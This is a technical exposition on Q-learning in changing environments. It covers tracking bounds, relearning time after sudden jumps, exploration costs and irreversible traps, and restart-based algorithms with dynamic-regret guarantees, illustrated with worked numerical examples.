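In the one-state world, β is 1−γ, so the drift and noise terms have the same form as the lag v/(α(1−γ)) and the noise of order √α. The factor D^2.5 is a serious weakness for large tables, because it equals 100,000 for a table with 100 entries. The target must stay in a bounded region, which is a mild restriction if the rewards are bounded.

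The theorem does not cover ordinary Q-learning, because it assumes that the average update is twice continuously differentiable, and the maximum in that update has a kink wherever two actions tie. The theorem also requires the moving target to be smooth, but the target has a kink too. In the two-route world, Q_t*(left) is 10 as long as the right-hand reward is below 1, and above that it rises nine times as fast as the reward. Smoothness therefore fails when a different action becomes the best one, which is when drift matters most.

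A smoothed maximum would remove the kinks but slightly change the target. Kumar and colleagues' stability assumption would then be easier to meet than it is in general. They warn that a system with changing rules can be unstable even if it would be stable under each rule separately. This cannot happen with Bellman operators, smoothed or not, because they all shrink distances, measured in the same way, by at least the same factor. The noise condition would still need checking for a learner that updates one entry at a time along a single run.

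Khodadadian's theorem has no smoothness problem, but it covers only affine maps, which don't take a maximum over the estimates. Such maps are enough for evaluating a given policy, and he applies the theorem to a learner with a simulator that can sample from every state. He leaves learning from a single run through a changing world to future work.

A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no error bound for Q-learning, with the maximum over actions and noisy samples in its update, in a world that keeps drifting at a steady rate. The trade-off in the one-state world is a good guide to choosing α, but it is not a guarantee for a full Q-table.

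### Tracking in a fixed world

Sutton and colleagues argued in 2007 that tracking can beat converging even if the world never changes. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, because the theorem applies only if the learner's state contains everything that affects what happens next. Where the theorem applies, shrinking step sizes bring a learner's error to zero, while a tracker's estimates stay noisy.

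Tracking can also be more accurate in a world that doesn't drift without limit, such as the delivery driver's. Suppose a road's average reward is 1 in summer and 0 in winter, each season lasts 1,000 trips, and each reward has noise with σ = 1. If the state includes the season, this world is fixed. A learner that cannot see the season, with γ = 0 and α = 1/n, converges to 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every trip. With α = 0.05, its typical error is only about 0.19, because it relearns the road's value early in each season and uses it for the rest.

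The tracker's advantage depends on long seasons. If the road's average reward switched at random between 0 and 1 on every trip, recent trips would not help predict the next one, and the tracker's estimate would only be a noisier version of the same 0.5 average.

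## How long relearning takes after a sudden change

In the seasonal example, the road's value jumps when summer turns to winter. The bounds for drift are of little use here, because they apply to a target that moves only slightly between updates. A sudden change is a jump in rewards or transitions that is large compared with what the learner can correct in a few updates. If the jump happens only once, the convergence theorem for a fixed world still applies, but it gives no limit on how long relearning takes.

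### Restarting the theorem at the jump

Suppose the world changes at some time J and never again. The learner's table at J then serves as a new starting table. Since the starting table doesn't affect the limit, Q-learning converges to the new Q* if the theorem's other conditions hold after J. The same argument covers any finite number of changes if J is the time of the last one.

The Robbins–Monro conditions carry over automatically, but the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often after J, and earlier visits don't count. So exploration must continue after the jump, and the new world must let the learner reach every state from wherever it is at J. Nanda and Chen's example of states that a learner can't get back to applies here too, since a jump can close a route. The new rewards must also be bounded, and the new transitions must depend only on the current state and action.

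Csáji and Monostori's theorem for (ε,δ)-MDPs leads to the same result. Their definition allows finitely many large deviations, so the new world can serve as the base MDP, with ε and δ, and therefore κ, equal to zero. The original definition of an ε-MDP limits the deviation at every moment, so ε would have to be as large as the whole jump.

Neither argument gives a time. Csáji and Monostori list finite-time bounds for changing worlds among the problems they leave open.

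### A long past slows relearning

In the simplest case, with no look-ahead (γ = 0) and a step size of 1/n on the n-th visit, the Q-value of a state-action pair is the average of all its rewards so far. If the reward jumps after n₀ visits, the old rewards make up a share n₀/(n₀+k) of the average after k more visits. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes k = 9n₀ visits. A learner that had visited the pair once a day for a year before the jump would need another nine years of daily visits to achieve this.

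Relearning takes far longer with look-ahead. In the world with one state and one action, each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1−γ), so the updates between visit n₀ and visit N together multiply it by about (n₀/N)^(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, N must be 10^10 times n₀ to reduce the error tenfold.

The table shows how many more visits a tenfold reduction takes with γ = 0.9 and no noise.

| Step size on the n-th visit | Jump after 1,000 visits | Jump after 1 million visits |
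|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 trillion | 10 quadrillion |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 46,000 | about 2.6 million |
| 1/(1 + 0.1n) | about 9,100 | about 9 million |
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 |

With the rescaled step size, 1/(1 + 0.1n), a new learner needs only 90 visits, but a learner that trained for a long time before the change recovers more slowly than it would with 1/n^0.8. With either step size, or with 1/n, recovery is slower the longer the learner trained before the change.

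Under any step-size schedule that satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions, the number of visits needed to recover from a sudden change will exceed any fixed limit if the change comes late enough. The conditions require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, which removes noise in a fixed world but also forces the step sizes to shrink to zero. With a constant step size, recovery time doesn't depend on how long the learner has been running, but the table no longer converges in a noisy world.

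The visit count causes more of the delay than the old values in the table do. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 in both worlds, every correct value lies between 0 and 10, so no value in the old table is more than 10 from its new correct value. A table of zeros can be just as far off. If a learner kept its old table but restarted its visit count from zero, its steps would be as large as a new learner's.

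### The policy can recover before the values

Suppose the right-hand route's reward in the two-route world jumps from 0.5 to 2, while the left-hand route still pays 1. The correct values rise from 10 to 19 for left and from 9.5 to 20 for right. The learner's table starts with the values that were correct before the change, so its largest error is 10.5.

While the entry for left is larger, the target for right is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With α = 0.1, four visits raise the entry for right from 9.5 to 10.02, just above the entry for left, which makes the greedy choice correct. A learner with ε = 0.1 goes right on 5% of its steps, so the four visits take about 80 steps on average. Cutting the largest error in the table tenfold takes about 650 steps, because the value of the left-hand route also has to rise, and the learner rarely visits that route once the greedy choice has switched to right.

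With α = 1/n, the policy recovers once the number of visits to the right-hand route has grown by half. After a million steps, the learner has gone right about 50,000 times, so it needs 25,000 more visits, or about 500,000 steps. This is slow, but much faster than reaching accurate values, which requires the number of visits to grow by a factor of 10^10. Recovery takes longer when the reward rises by less. If the right-hand reward had risen only to 1.01, the target for right would have been 10.01, and the entry would have had to cover 98% of the distance from 9.5 to that target to pass 10. The number of visits would then have had to grow 51-fold.

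Q-learning updates an action's value only when the learner takes that action, so an action that looks bad gets few updates. *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates* (Abdallah and Kaisers, 2016) compares Q-learning with an imaginary learner that updates every action at every step, in a task where one action pays 1 and the other pays −1. Over 1,000 steps, the two learners' values differed least when Q-learning chose both actions equally often, and the difference grew rapidly as its choices became more lopsided. Raising α did not remove the problem.

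Their remedy is to repeat each update 1/π times, where π is the probability with which the learner chose the action. For small α, this is nearly the same as a single update with step size

1 − (1−α)^(1/π)

An older method instead divides α by π. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.05, that gives a step size of 2, so the step size has to be capped. Abdallah and Kaisers' formula always gives a step size below 1, and here it gives 0.88. With that step size, the first trip to the right after the jump in the two-route world would raise that entry to 10.8 and correct the policy. This would take 20 steps on average instead of 80.

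However, a step size of 0.88 almost replaces the entry with a single sample. If the right-hand route's rewards were noisy, one lucky trip could send the learner the wrong way. Like any method that learns only from experience, this one also cannot adjust until the first visit.

### The old optimum as a starting table

Nanda and Chen's finite-time bound suits the restart argument well because their step size and exploration settings are constant, so the learner keeps only its table and current state from before the change. Dividing all rewards by the largest reward in either world satisfies the bound's limits on the rewards and the starting table.

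Let D be the largest difference between the old and new Q*, and start from the old one. The part of the bound that comes from the starting table is 3D²(1 − αc₁)^k after k steps. It falls below ξ² once

k ≥ ln(3D²/ξ²)/(αc₁)

The size of the jump appears only inside the logarithm, so the recovery time depends mainly on αc₁. The quantities in c₁ that describe the world must come from the new world. In the corridor of eleven rooms, halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024, while a jump ten times larger adds only 4.6/(αc₁) steps.

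In the two-route world with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, c₁ is 0.0025. With α = 0.1, the formula gives about 23,000 steps for the part of the error due to the old table to shrink tenfold, compared with roughly 650 in the example. The worst-case factor in Lee's analysis gives about 4,600. These formulas cover only how the old table is forgotten and leave out noise. At the tiny step sizes for which Nanda and Chen's full bound is informative, the first formula gives over 100 billion steps to forget the old table.

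Restarting a bound at the jump can also make it much tighter. In Khodadadian's tracking bound, which covers updates without a maximum, a jump of size D counts as movement of the target and adds D²/(α²(1−γ)²) to the allowed total squared error. Restarting the bound at the jump makes D the starting error, which adds only D²/(α(1−γ)). For the jump of 10 in the drift example, this lowers the allowed total, excluding noise, from about 180 million to 136,000, which is twice the actual total.

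### Choosing the step size before the jump

*Recursive Adaptation of Stepsize Parameter for Non-stationary Environments* points out that most reinforcement learning methods shrink the step size to zero because they assume that the true expected rewards are fixed. Levy, Vázquez-Abad and Costa (2006), in *Adaptive stepsize selection for online Q-learning in a non-stationary environment*, drop that assumption and study Q-learning that runs directly in its target environment, where the MDP undergoes large, sudden changes. They say the step sizes must stay above some positive bound to track these changes. Their algorithm adjusts the step size automatically to balance accuracy against speed of reaction, and aims to track the optimal policy with a confidence level chosen in advance.

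A companion paper, Costa and Vázquez-Abad (2006), *Adaptive stepsize selection for tracking in a non-stationary environment*, explains how the method handles infrequent "regime changes". It adapts as fast as it can while limiting the probability that the estimates leave a chosen range of acceptable error. The paper calls this pre-emptive rather than reactive, because the learner prepares for a jump instead of waiting for signs of one.

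In the one-state world with γ = 0.9 and reward noise of standard deviation 1, the lasting error has a variance of about 5α. If this error is roughly normal and should stay within ±1 for 95% of the time, α can be at most about 0.052. Reducing the error tenfold after a jump then takes about 440 visits. Halving the acceptable range to ±0.5 lowers the largest α to 0.013 and raises the recovery time fourfold, to about 1,770 visits.

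This rule gives a recovery time for the one-state world, but a full Q-table is more complicated because some state-action pairs are rarely visited and each update takes a maximum over the next state's action values. *Change-point monitoring for online stochastic approximations* (Levy and Vázquez-Abad, 2010), a later paper, addresses frequent, significant jumps by monitoring for the changes themselves.

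### Keeping the old table in a changed factory

Csáji and Monostori tested Q-learning after a single sudden change in a scheduling problem. The learner had to assign a few dozen jobs, each a sequence of tasks, to 20 resources such as machines, some of them interchangeable. The aim was to finish the last task as early as possible. At time 100, either a resource broke down, a new one became available, a new job arrived, or an existing job was cancelled. Csáji and Monostori averaged 100 random samples of each kind of change.

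After the event, the learner either kept its outdated values and continued learning, or started from scratch. Csáji and Monostori found that keeping the old values was much more efficient, but they plotted the restarted learner only for the breakdown and did not give a recovery time. The result was one reason they studied how Q* depends on the world. They also took it as a sign that Q* usually changes much less than their worst-case bounds allow.

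That is plausible for these events, since losing one of 20 resources leaves most of the problem unchanged. It may not hold for other sudden changes. In the two-route world, when the right-hand reward rises to 2, the old table is 10.5 from the new Q* and a table of zeros is 20 away. But if both rewards fall to zero, the table of zeros is correct and the old table is off by 10.

Their other learning experiment, *Varying Grid World*, has limited relevance to recovery because the world changed at every step rather than in a single jump. The learner used Sarsa, and each world was a random 10 by 10 grid with ten mines. The reward was −5 for an ordinary step, −100 for hitting a mine and 100 for reaching the goal. Whatever action the learner chose, it might land in a random neighbouring cell, and the probability of this changed from step to step up to a set limit. The rewards also changed by a random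 amount, up to a separate limit. For each pair of limits, Csáji and Monostori ran 10,000 episodes in each of 1,000 worlds.

| Variation at every step | Average total reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5 |
| Costs by up to 50 | 42.7 |
| Costs by up to 100 | 6.8 |
| Random moves with probability up to 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Random moves with probability up to 1 | −46.0 |
| Both at their maximum | −68.7 |

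The signs are reversed here because the original gives costs. Csáji and Monostori conclude that changes in transitions do much more harm than changes in costs, but the two aren't quite comparable. The changes in costs average to zero, so a learner that already knew the best policy would lose nothing from them on average. Random moves near mines would hurt even a perfect policy, and the totals don't separate this unavoidable loss from the loss due to poor learning.

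### Jumps that keep coming

The restart argument works only if the jumps eventually stop. Otherwise, there is no final fixed world for the table to converge to, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the limit.

A learner with step size 1/n can fail to converge even if the jumps become ever rarer. Suppose there is one action, γ = 0, and the reward switches between 0 and 1 after 1,000 visits, 10,000 visits, 100,000 visits and so on. Each phase after the first is nine times as long as all the earlier phases combined, which reduces the error tenfold. The estimate ends up swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. If the jumps come at regular intervals instead, the estimate converges to the average reward, as it did for the driver who couldn't see the season.

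With a constant step size, the estimate's accuracy depends on how the interval between jumps compares with the recovery time. Suppose the correct value in the one-state world with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 alternates between two levels. With 230 visits between jumps, the estimate ends each phase off by about 9% of the distance between the levels. With only 23 visits, it stays between 44% and 56% of the way from one level to the other and is never close to either correct value.

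Csáji and Monostori's theorem still applies if the jumps never stop, but ε and δ must then be large enough to cover them. If the right-hand reward keeps switching between 0.5 and 2, the best choice of base MDP gives δ = 0.75 and an error bound of κ = 300, although no correct value in either world exceeds 20.

Q-learning can still converge when the jumps have more structure. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) studies a setting where a hidden mode selects one of finitely many MDPs at each step. The mode follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one, and the MDPs can differ by any amount. The paper proves that Q-learning with Robbins–Monro step sizes converges if the learner visits every combination of state, action and mode infinitely often. It converges to the Q* of an averaged world, in which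 each mode is weighted by its long-run share of time. An earlier paper on adaptive filtering, *Sign-regressor adaptive filtering algorithms for Markovian parameters* (2014), also found that a tracking algorithm follows an average when the hidden chain changes fast.

The right-hand reward averages 1.25 if it is 0.5 in one mode and 2 in the other, and both modes are equally common. Q-learning then converges to 12.5 for right and 12.25 for left, so the greedy learner always goes right, which is the wrong choice half the time. This happens even if each mode lasts a million steps on average, long enough for a learner with a constant step size to adapt. Amiri and Magnússon likewise simulated a radio link with four hidden channel conditions and measured the distance to the averaged world's Q*, not to the best values for the current channel.

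The theorem is also too broad as stated, because the mode can influence which states the learner visits. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, two modes, also called A and B, and only one action. At each step, the learner moves to the room that matches the current mode with probability 0.9, and the mode stays the same with probability 0.99. A room gives a reward of 1 if it matches the mode and 0 otherwise. All the stated conditions hold, and the averaged world gives 0.5 in each room, so by the theorem both values should converge to 5 with γ = 0.9. But because the mode influences where the learner moves, the learner is usually in the matching room. Its average reward is 0.892, and both values converge to 8.92.

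The theorem holds if the mode is drawn at random, independently at each step, because the world is then an ordinary fixed MDP. It also holds if the modes differ only in their rewards and the learner's behaviour is fixed, because the mode then doesn't affect which states the learner visits.

Amiri and Magnússon argue that a learner must settle for the average because, in the worst case, no method can identify the current mode better than guessing. However, their proof uses modes with identical transitions and leaves rewards out of the history available to the method. In the two-route world, a single trip to the right is enough to identify the mode.

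## Losses, unnoticed changes and traps after a sudden change

Even a learner that is certain to recover from a sudden change, and to recover quickly, can lose a lot of reward before it does. A learner may also take a very long time to notice the change, or fall into a trap before it can adapt.

### Reward lost while the table catches up

Suppose a learner in the two-route world has taken each route 10,000 times with step size 1/n. Its table is exactly correct, with values of 10 for left and 9.5 for right, and it now acts greedily. Then the reward for going left drops from 1 to −10, while the reward for going right stays at 0.5.

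The first bad trip gives a target of −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, which is 11 below the entry for left. But the step size is about 1/10,000, so the entry falls by only 0.0011. It has to fall by 0.5 before right looks better, which takes 467 trips. Each trip earns 10.5 less than going right would have, so the learner loses about 4,900 in reward before it first switches. With α = 0.1, the first bad trip lowers the entry to 8.9 and the learner switches at once.

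If the reward drops further, the learner switches sooner but loses about the same total reward. If the reward fell to −100, the learner would switch after 50 trips, having lost about 5,000. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of earlier visits.

The switch isn't final, either. The old entry of 9.5 for right assumed that the learner would go left afterwards and earn 1 on every step. The correct value is now 5, so the entry starts to fall as soon as the learner goes right. When it drops below the entry for left, the learner goes left again. With α = 0.1, this happens four more times over about 200 steps, for a total loss of 52.5. With α = 1/n, the learner goes left about 1,400 times in the first 100,000 steps after the change and loses about 15,000.

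The theorem does not cover any of this. It guarantees that both learners reach the same limit in this noise-free world if they keep trying both routes, and this would still hold if every bad trip carried a penalty of a million.

The size of the error in the table also does not show how much reward is at stake. Suppose the routes give rewards of 1 and 0.99, and the second reward rises to 1.01. No correct value moves by more than 0.11, yet the best action reverses. The learner could keep its old table and take the worse route forever while still meeting a guarantee that every entry is within 0.11 of its correct value. It would lose only 0.01 per step, but that adds up to 10,000 over a million steps.

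A learner can lose more reward after a change that keeps the best action the same than after one that reverses it. If both rewards in the original two-route world fall by 10, to −9 and −9.5, left is still better, so a learner that kept going left would lose nothing. But a greedy Q-learner with α = 0.1 lowers the entry for whichever route it has just taken, which makes the other route look better. As the two entries fall together toward −90, the learner goes right about 300 times. It loses about 150, nearly three times as much as when only the left-hand reward fell.

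### Improvements on a route the learner has stopped using

In these examples, the learner finds out about the change on its next trip. But if the left-hand reward stays at 1 while the right-hand reward rises from 0.5 to 5, a learner that keeps going left still receives exactly what its table predicts, and every update has an error of zero. It can't detect the change until it goes right.

Suppose the learner is ε-greedy with ε = 1/t at time t, and the reward rises at time T. At each later step the learner goes right with probability 1/(2t), so by time mT the expected number of tries is about ½ ln m. This reaches 1 when m = e² ≈ 7.4, about 6.4T steps after the change, or 64,000 steps if the change comes after 10,000. The learner misses out on 4 in reward at each of those steps.

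The probability that the learner still hasn't tried the right-hand route by time mT is about 1/√m. Half of learners try it within 3T steps, but one in ten still hasn't after 99T. These probabilities shrink so slowly that the average wait is infinite. The premise of infinitely many visits still holds, so the theorem guarantees that the learner will eventually discover the improvement.

One try of right may not be enough. With α = 0.1, the first try raises the entry for right from 9.5 to 9.95, still below the entry for left. The second raises it to 10.36 and corrects the policy, but the expected number of tries reaches two only after nearly 54T steps. A learner with a constant ε of 0.1 makes two tries in about 40 steps on average.

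### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

Richard Sutton tested both kinds of change in two maze experiments in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. His learners used Dyna-Q, which is Q-learning with extra updates from a learned model, and made ten of these extra updates for each real step. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and returned the learner to the start, and all other moves gave 0.

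He also tested Dyna-Q+, a version with an exploration bonus. If the learner last tried an action in a state τ steps ago, the update adds κ√τ to the action's reward, where κ is a small constant, so an action becomes more attractive the longer it goes untried. The model also includes actions the learner has never tried, initially set to give no reward and leave the learner where it is. Planning can then carry a bonus back through the maze, so the learner may walk a long way to test a distant action.

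In the blocking experiment, a short path to the goal was open for 1,000 steps. Sutton then blocked it, opened a longer one elsewhere, and ran the learners for another 2,000 steps. In results averaged over 50 runs, Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus. A third learner, Dyna-AHC, which stores its policy separately from its values, received almost no reward after the change.

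In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was open at first. After 3,000 steps, when all three learners had learned this path, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the long path open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. More planning would not have helped Dyna-Q, which had no bonus, because its model still had a wall where the shortcut now was.

These learners all planned with a model, which plain Q-learning doesn't have. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, reran the blocking experiment on a 6-by-9 grid and included plain Q-learning. All versions in the table used α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. The rewards are averages over 30 runs, with standard errors.

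| Learner | Imagined updates per step | Reward in the 1,000 steps before the change | Reward in the 2,000 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 2.9 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Dyna-Q | 5 | 34.4 ± 4.9 | 4.8 ± 3.0 |
| Dyna-Q | 50 | 42.2 ± 5.3 | 9.8 ± 4.0 |
| Dyna-Q+ | 50 | 37.4 ± 3.7 | 9.6 ± 2.8 |

Plain Q-learning reached the goal less than once on average in the 2,000 steps after the change. But it had reached the goal only about three times before the change, so it had barely learned the first maze, and the run is a weak test of relearning. The Dyna-Q results are also less reassuring than Sutton's. A standard error of 4.0 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 22, more than twice the average of 9.8. Since rewards can't be negative, a few runs must have recovered well while most gained little. Rawat found no clear difference between Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ after the change,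 and suggests that a longer run or a larger bonus might reveal one.

The mechanism in the blocking maze carries over to plain Q-learning, but it is slow. If the learner has learned the first maze well and walks into the closed gap, it stays where it is. The target is then 0.95 times the entry being updated, so with α = 0.1 the entry falls by only 0.5%. If the next-best move was to step aside and come back, the learner bumps into the wall 21 times before another move looks better. The entries for neighbouring cells are also too high, because they were learned while the gap was open. These entries are used in each other's targets, so all the values behind the wall have to fall before the learner wanders far enough to find the new opening.

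The shortcut is even harder to learn. Plain Q-learning has no model of a wall, but its values for the moves toward the shortcut date from when those moves led nowhere, and only new visits can correct them. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the learner makes any particular random move with probability 0.025. If the shortcut starts three steps off the usual path, and the greedy moves there lead back to the path, the learner has a 1 in 64,000 chance of reaching it on one pass. Even a successful trip passes the improved value back by only one cell, so the learner has to repeat it several times.

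A bonus makes testing more regular than random picks do. In the two-route world with κ = 0.01, and with enough planning to keep the table up to date, the bonus offsets the gap of 0.5 after about 2,500 steps. The learner then tries the right-hand route once and starts waiting again. It loses about 0.0002 per step this way, compared with 0.025 for ε = 0.1, but it may not notice an improvement for up to 2,500 steps, instead of an average of 20. The wait grows with the square of the gap, so the learner would test a route that looked worse by 5 only every 250,000 steps.

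Sutton suggested learning the constant κ from how variable the world is. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derive the bonus from a statistical model of the learner's uncertainty and compare the result with Dyna in mazes whose barriers can move. Their method is approximate because the best balance between exploring and using what the learner knows is generally intractable to compute.

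### Why every way of exploring has a price

Keeping ε constant solves the problem of slow discovery of improvements in the two-route world, but it reduces the learner's reward even if the world never changes. With ε = 0.1 and a perfect table, the learner loses 25,000 in reward over a million steps in a fixed world.

The best constant ε depends on when the change comes. Suppose the right-hand reward jumps to 5 after T steps, and the step size is large enough for one try to correct the policy. Exploration costs 0.25ε per step before the change, and the wait for the first try costs 4 per step for an average of 2/ε steps. The expected loss is

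0.25εT + 8/ε

which is smallest at ε = √(32/T), where it equals 2√(2T). For a change after a million steps, the best ε is about 0.006 and the loss about 2,800. But to choose this ε the learner would have to know in advance roughly when the change will come.

No scheme can improve on the square root in general. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study worlds with one state, several actions and noisy rewards. They divide T steps into equal periods and make the worst action the best during one period chosen at random. Suppose a policy would try that action N times in total if nothing changed. If there are many more periods than N, most contain too few tries to reveal the change, so the policy continues as before and loses reward for the whole period. A period can be as long as about T/N steps, so the expected loss is at least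 of order T/N.

A policy whose loss in a fixed world grows only like log T tries poor actions about log T times, so a badly timed change can cause a loss of at least order T/log T. If it tries them about √T times instead, the loss in a fixed world and the loss after a change balance at order √T. Garivier and Moulines prove that no policy can keep both losses below that order. This limit also applies to Q-learning, however it explores, because a world with one state is an MDP.

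Their simulation shows that a learner can react quickly to one change and very slowly to the next. In a run of 10,000 steps, three actions gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise 0. The third probability rose to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at step 5,000. UCB-1, a standard method, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. It found the improved third action quickly because it had rarely tried that action, so the bonus was large. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the first action. If it had used the third action for all 2,000 steps at 0.9, it would have needed about 8,000 more tries for that action's average to fall to 0.5, the first action's probability, and only 5,000 steps remained.

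Noise makes the dilemma worse, because one disappointing reward may be bad luck. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) considers a learner that knows every possible average reward but not when the change will happen. If this learner reacts too readily, it loses reward by responding to changes that haven't happened, but too much caution makes it respond late to a real one. Methods that watch for changes face the same tradeoff, and they too can learn about a route only by taking it.

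### Changes that create traps

The losses so far come from delay, and a learner that keeps exploring can end them. After some changes, exploring can't end the losses. Suppose the bridge on the left-hand route collapses, so that going left now gives no reward and drops the learner into a ditch with no way out. The reward in the ditch is always 0, and the ditch's Q-table entries are already 0.

The learner's table still has 10 for left and 9.5 for right, so the learner goes left on the first trip and falls in. With α = 0.1, its last update lowers the entry for left to 9. The table now correctly ranks right above left, but the learner never gets to use that ranking. The correct values are 0 for left and 5 for right, so the entries stay too high by 9 and 4.5 forever.

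The learner visits a route only once more, so the convergence theorem's requirement of infinitely many visits fails, even though every other condition can hold. The change destroys escapability, a property described in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026). A state is escapable if the learner can leave it and reach the group of states that the optimal policy keeps revisiting. States that represent an irreparable failure, such as violating a safety constraint, are not escapable.

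Even a learner with correct values can eventually fall into a trap. Suppose the bridge is only weakened, so that each trip left still gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of ending in the ditch. With γ = 0.9, always going left is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.17, while always going right is worth 5. The optimal policy is therefore to keep going left, which leads to the ditch after 100 trips on average. Left remains optimal as long as the risk per trip is below about 11%. The discount factor gives so little weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away that losing them has little effect on which policy is optimal.

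### Permanent exploration in a dangerous world

Constant exploration doesn't help if the ditch is on the left, because the learner falls in before it can learn anything by exploring. If the ditch is on the right, exploration causes the fall. When the left-hand reward stays at 1 and the right-hand route now leads to the ditch, a greedy learner with its old table always goes left and collects 1 on every step. A learner with ε = 0.1 falls in after 20 steps on average and has a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 steps.

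Fading exploration only postpones the fall. With ε = 1/t, the chance of having avoided the ditch up to time mT is 1/√m, the same as the chance of missing the improvement to 5. It goes to zero as m grows, because any exploration that guarantees a visit to the right-hand route also guarantees the fall. If ε shrinks like 1/t² instead, the learner will probably stay safe, but it will probably also never discover an improvement.

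Until the learner first goes right, its experience is identical in these two worlds, so the probability p that it ever goes right is the same in both. It therefore misses the better route with probability 1−p in one world and falls into the ditch with probability p in the other. No exploration schedule can make both probabilities small. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and use it to explain why no learner can be guaranteed high reward without further assumptions.

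Most theory avoids the problem of traps through its assumptions. Plaut and colleagues list the usual ones, such as periodic resets or a world in which the learner can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach compares the learner only with the best behaviour from wherever its own mistakes have left it. By that standard, a learner stuck in a ditch it cannot leave performs perfectly, because all actions there are equally good.

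*An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) describes a 5-by-5 maze with three traps. A learner that tries to visit every cell will eventually enter a trap, most likely before it has learned the whole maze. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a much more general result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any environment of a broad class. Unless such an agent is assured of near-maximal rewards forever, it must try everything infinitely often. Every conceivable event then eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". According to the paper, "incapacitated" can be too dramatic a word, since a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing.

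Outside information can resolve this deadlock. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the learner can ask a mentor to demonstrate what they would do in the current state. It asks when the state is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Under standard assumptions, the learner's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero, even in worlds with irreversible mistakes.

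However, that guarantee assumes that the world's rules stay fixed. After a sudden change, the road to the collapsed bridge may look exactly as it did on the previous 10,000 trips, and a learner that asks for help only in unfamiliar states would then not ask.

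## Algorithms with guarantees for changing worlds

Plain Q-learning has no way to discard what it learned before a change, and no theorem limits how much reward it loses afterwards. Several algorithms built for changing worlds can discard old learning, and they have guarantees that limit the total reward lost over a run, though not guarantees of convergence.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

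Ordinary regret compares the learner with the single policy that would have collected the most reward over the whole run. If the better route switches from left to right halfway through, that policy takes the worse route half the time. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner at each moment with the best policy for that moment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on controlling physical systems, calls the fixed comparison inappropriate for changing worlds, so it uses dynamic regret.

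Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it for a run of M episodes with H steps each, or T = MH steps in total. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting because every episode ends. Let V*_m be the most that any policy can expect to earn in episode m, and V_m what the learner's policy can expect to earn. Then

dynamic regret = Σ_m (V*_m − V_m)

No algorithm can keep this small if the world changes completely in every episode, so the guarantees depend on the variation budget Δ. It adds up the largest change in any average reward and the largest summed change in any pair's transition probabilities, for every step h and every two successive episodes:

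Δ = Σ_m Σ_h (max_s,a |r_m+1,h(s,a) − r_m,h(s,a)| + max_s,a Σ_s′ |P_m+1,h(s′|s,a) − P_m,h(s′|s,a)|)

The budget covers jumps as well as drift because it counts only the sum of all changes, regardless of the size of each one. With one-step episodes, a reward that jumps by 0.75 between one episode and the next uses 0.75 of the budget, and so does a reward that rises by 0.00075 per episode for 1,000 episodes. By contrast, the bounds for worlds near a base MDP become useless if a large jump keeps recurring.

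However, small changes can use up a large budget if they happen often. A reward that alternately rises and falls by 0.01 each episode uses up 10,000 over a million episodes, though it never moves far from its base value.

### RestartQ-UCB

Mao and colleagues' algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is a form of Q-learning that divides the run into D epochs of equal length and discards everything it has learned at the end of each one. Its table of Q-values has a separate entry Q_h(s,a) for each step h of an episode.

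1. It sets every entry to H−h+1, the most that anyone could earn from step h onward, and sets all visit counts to zero.
2. It always takes the action with the largest entry. It needs no random picks, because an action keeps its very high starting value until the learner has tried it often enough to lower it.
3. It groups the visits to each entry into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. The entry changes only at the end of a stage.
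4. At that point it averages the rewards and next-state values from the stage just finished and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The result replaces the old entry only if it is lower.

In the simpler version, the bonus after a stage of n visits is (H+1)√(ln(2/p)/n), where p controls the chance that the guarantee fails. It keeps the entry above the correct value with high probability, so unlucky results don't make the algorithm stop choosing a good action. The bonus shrinks as the stages get longer.

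The original design had a second bonus to allow for changes within an epoch, which required knowing how much the world would change in each epoch. Mao and colleagues show that the algorithm can omit this bonus. The bonus adds the same amount to every entry's estimate, so leaving it out hardly affects which action looks best, and the resulting error doesn't worsen the order of the bound.

The resets in step 1 matter because, within an epoch, entries can only fall. If a neglected route improves, its entry can't rise until the next reset, which returns every action's entry to its highest possible value, so the learner has to test the route. Without scheduled resets, an ordinary learner may never detect the improvement.

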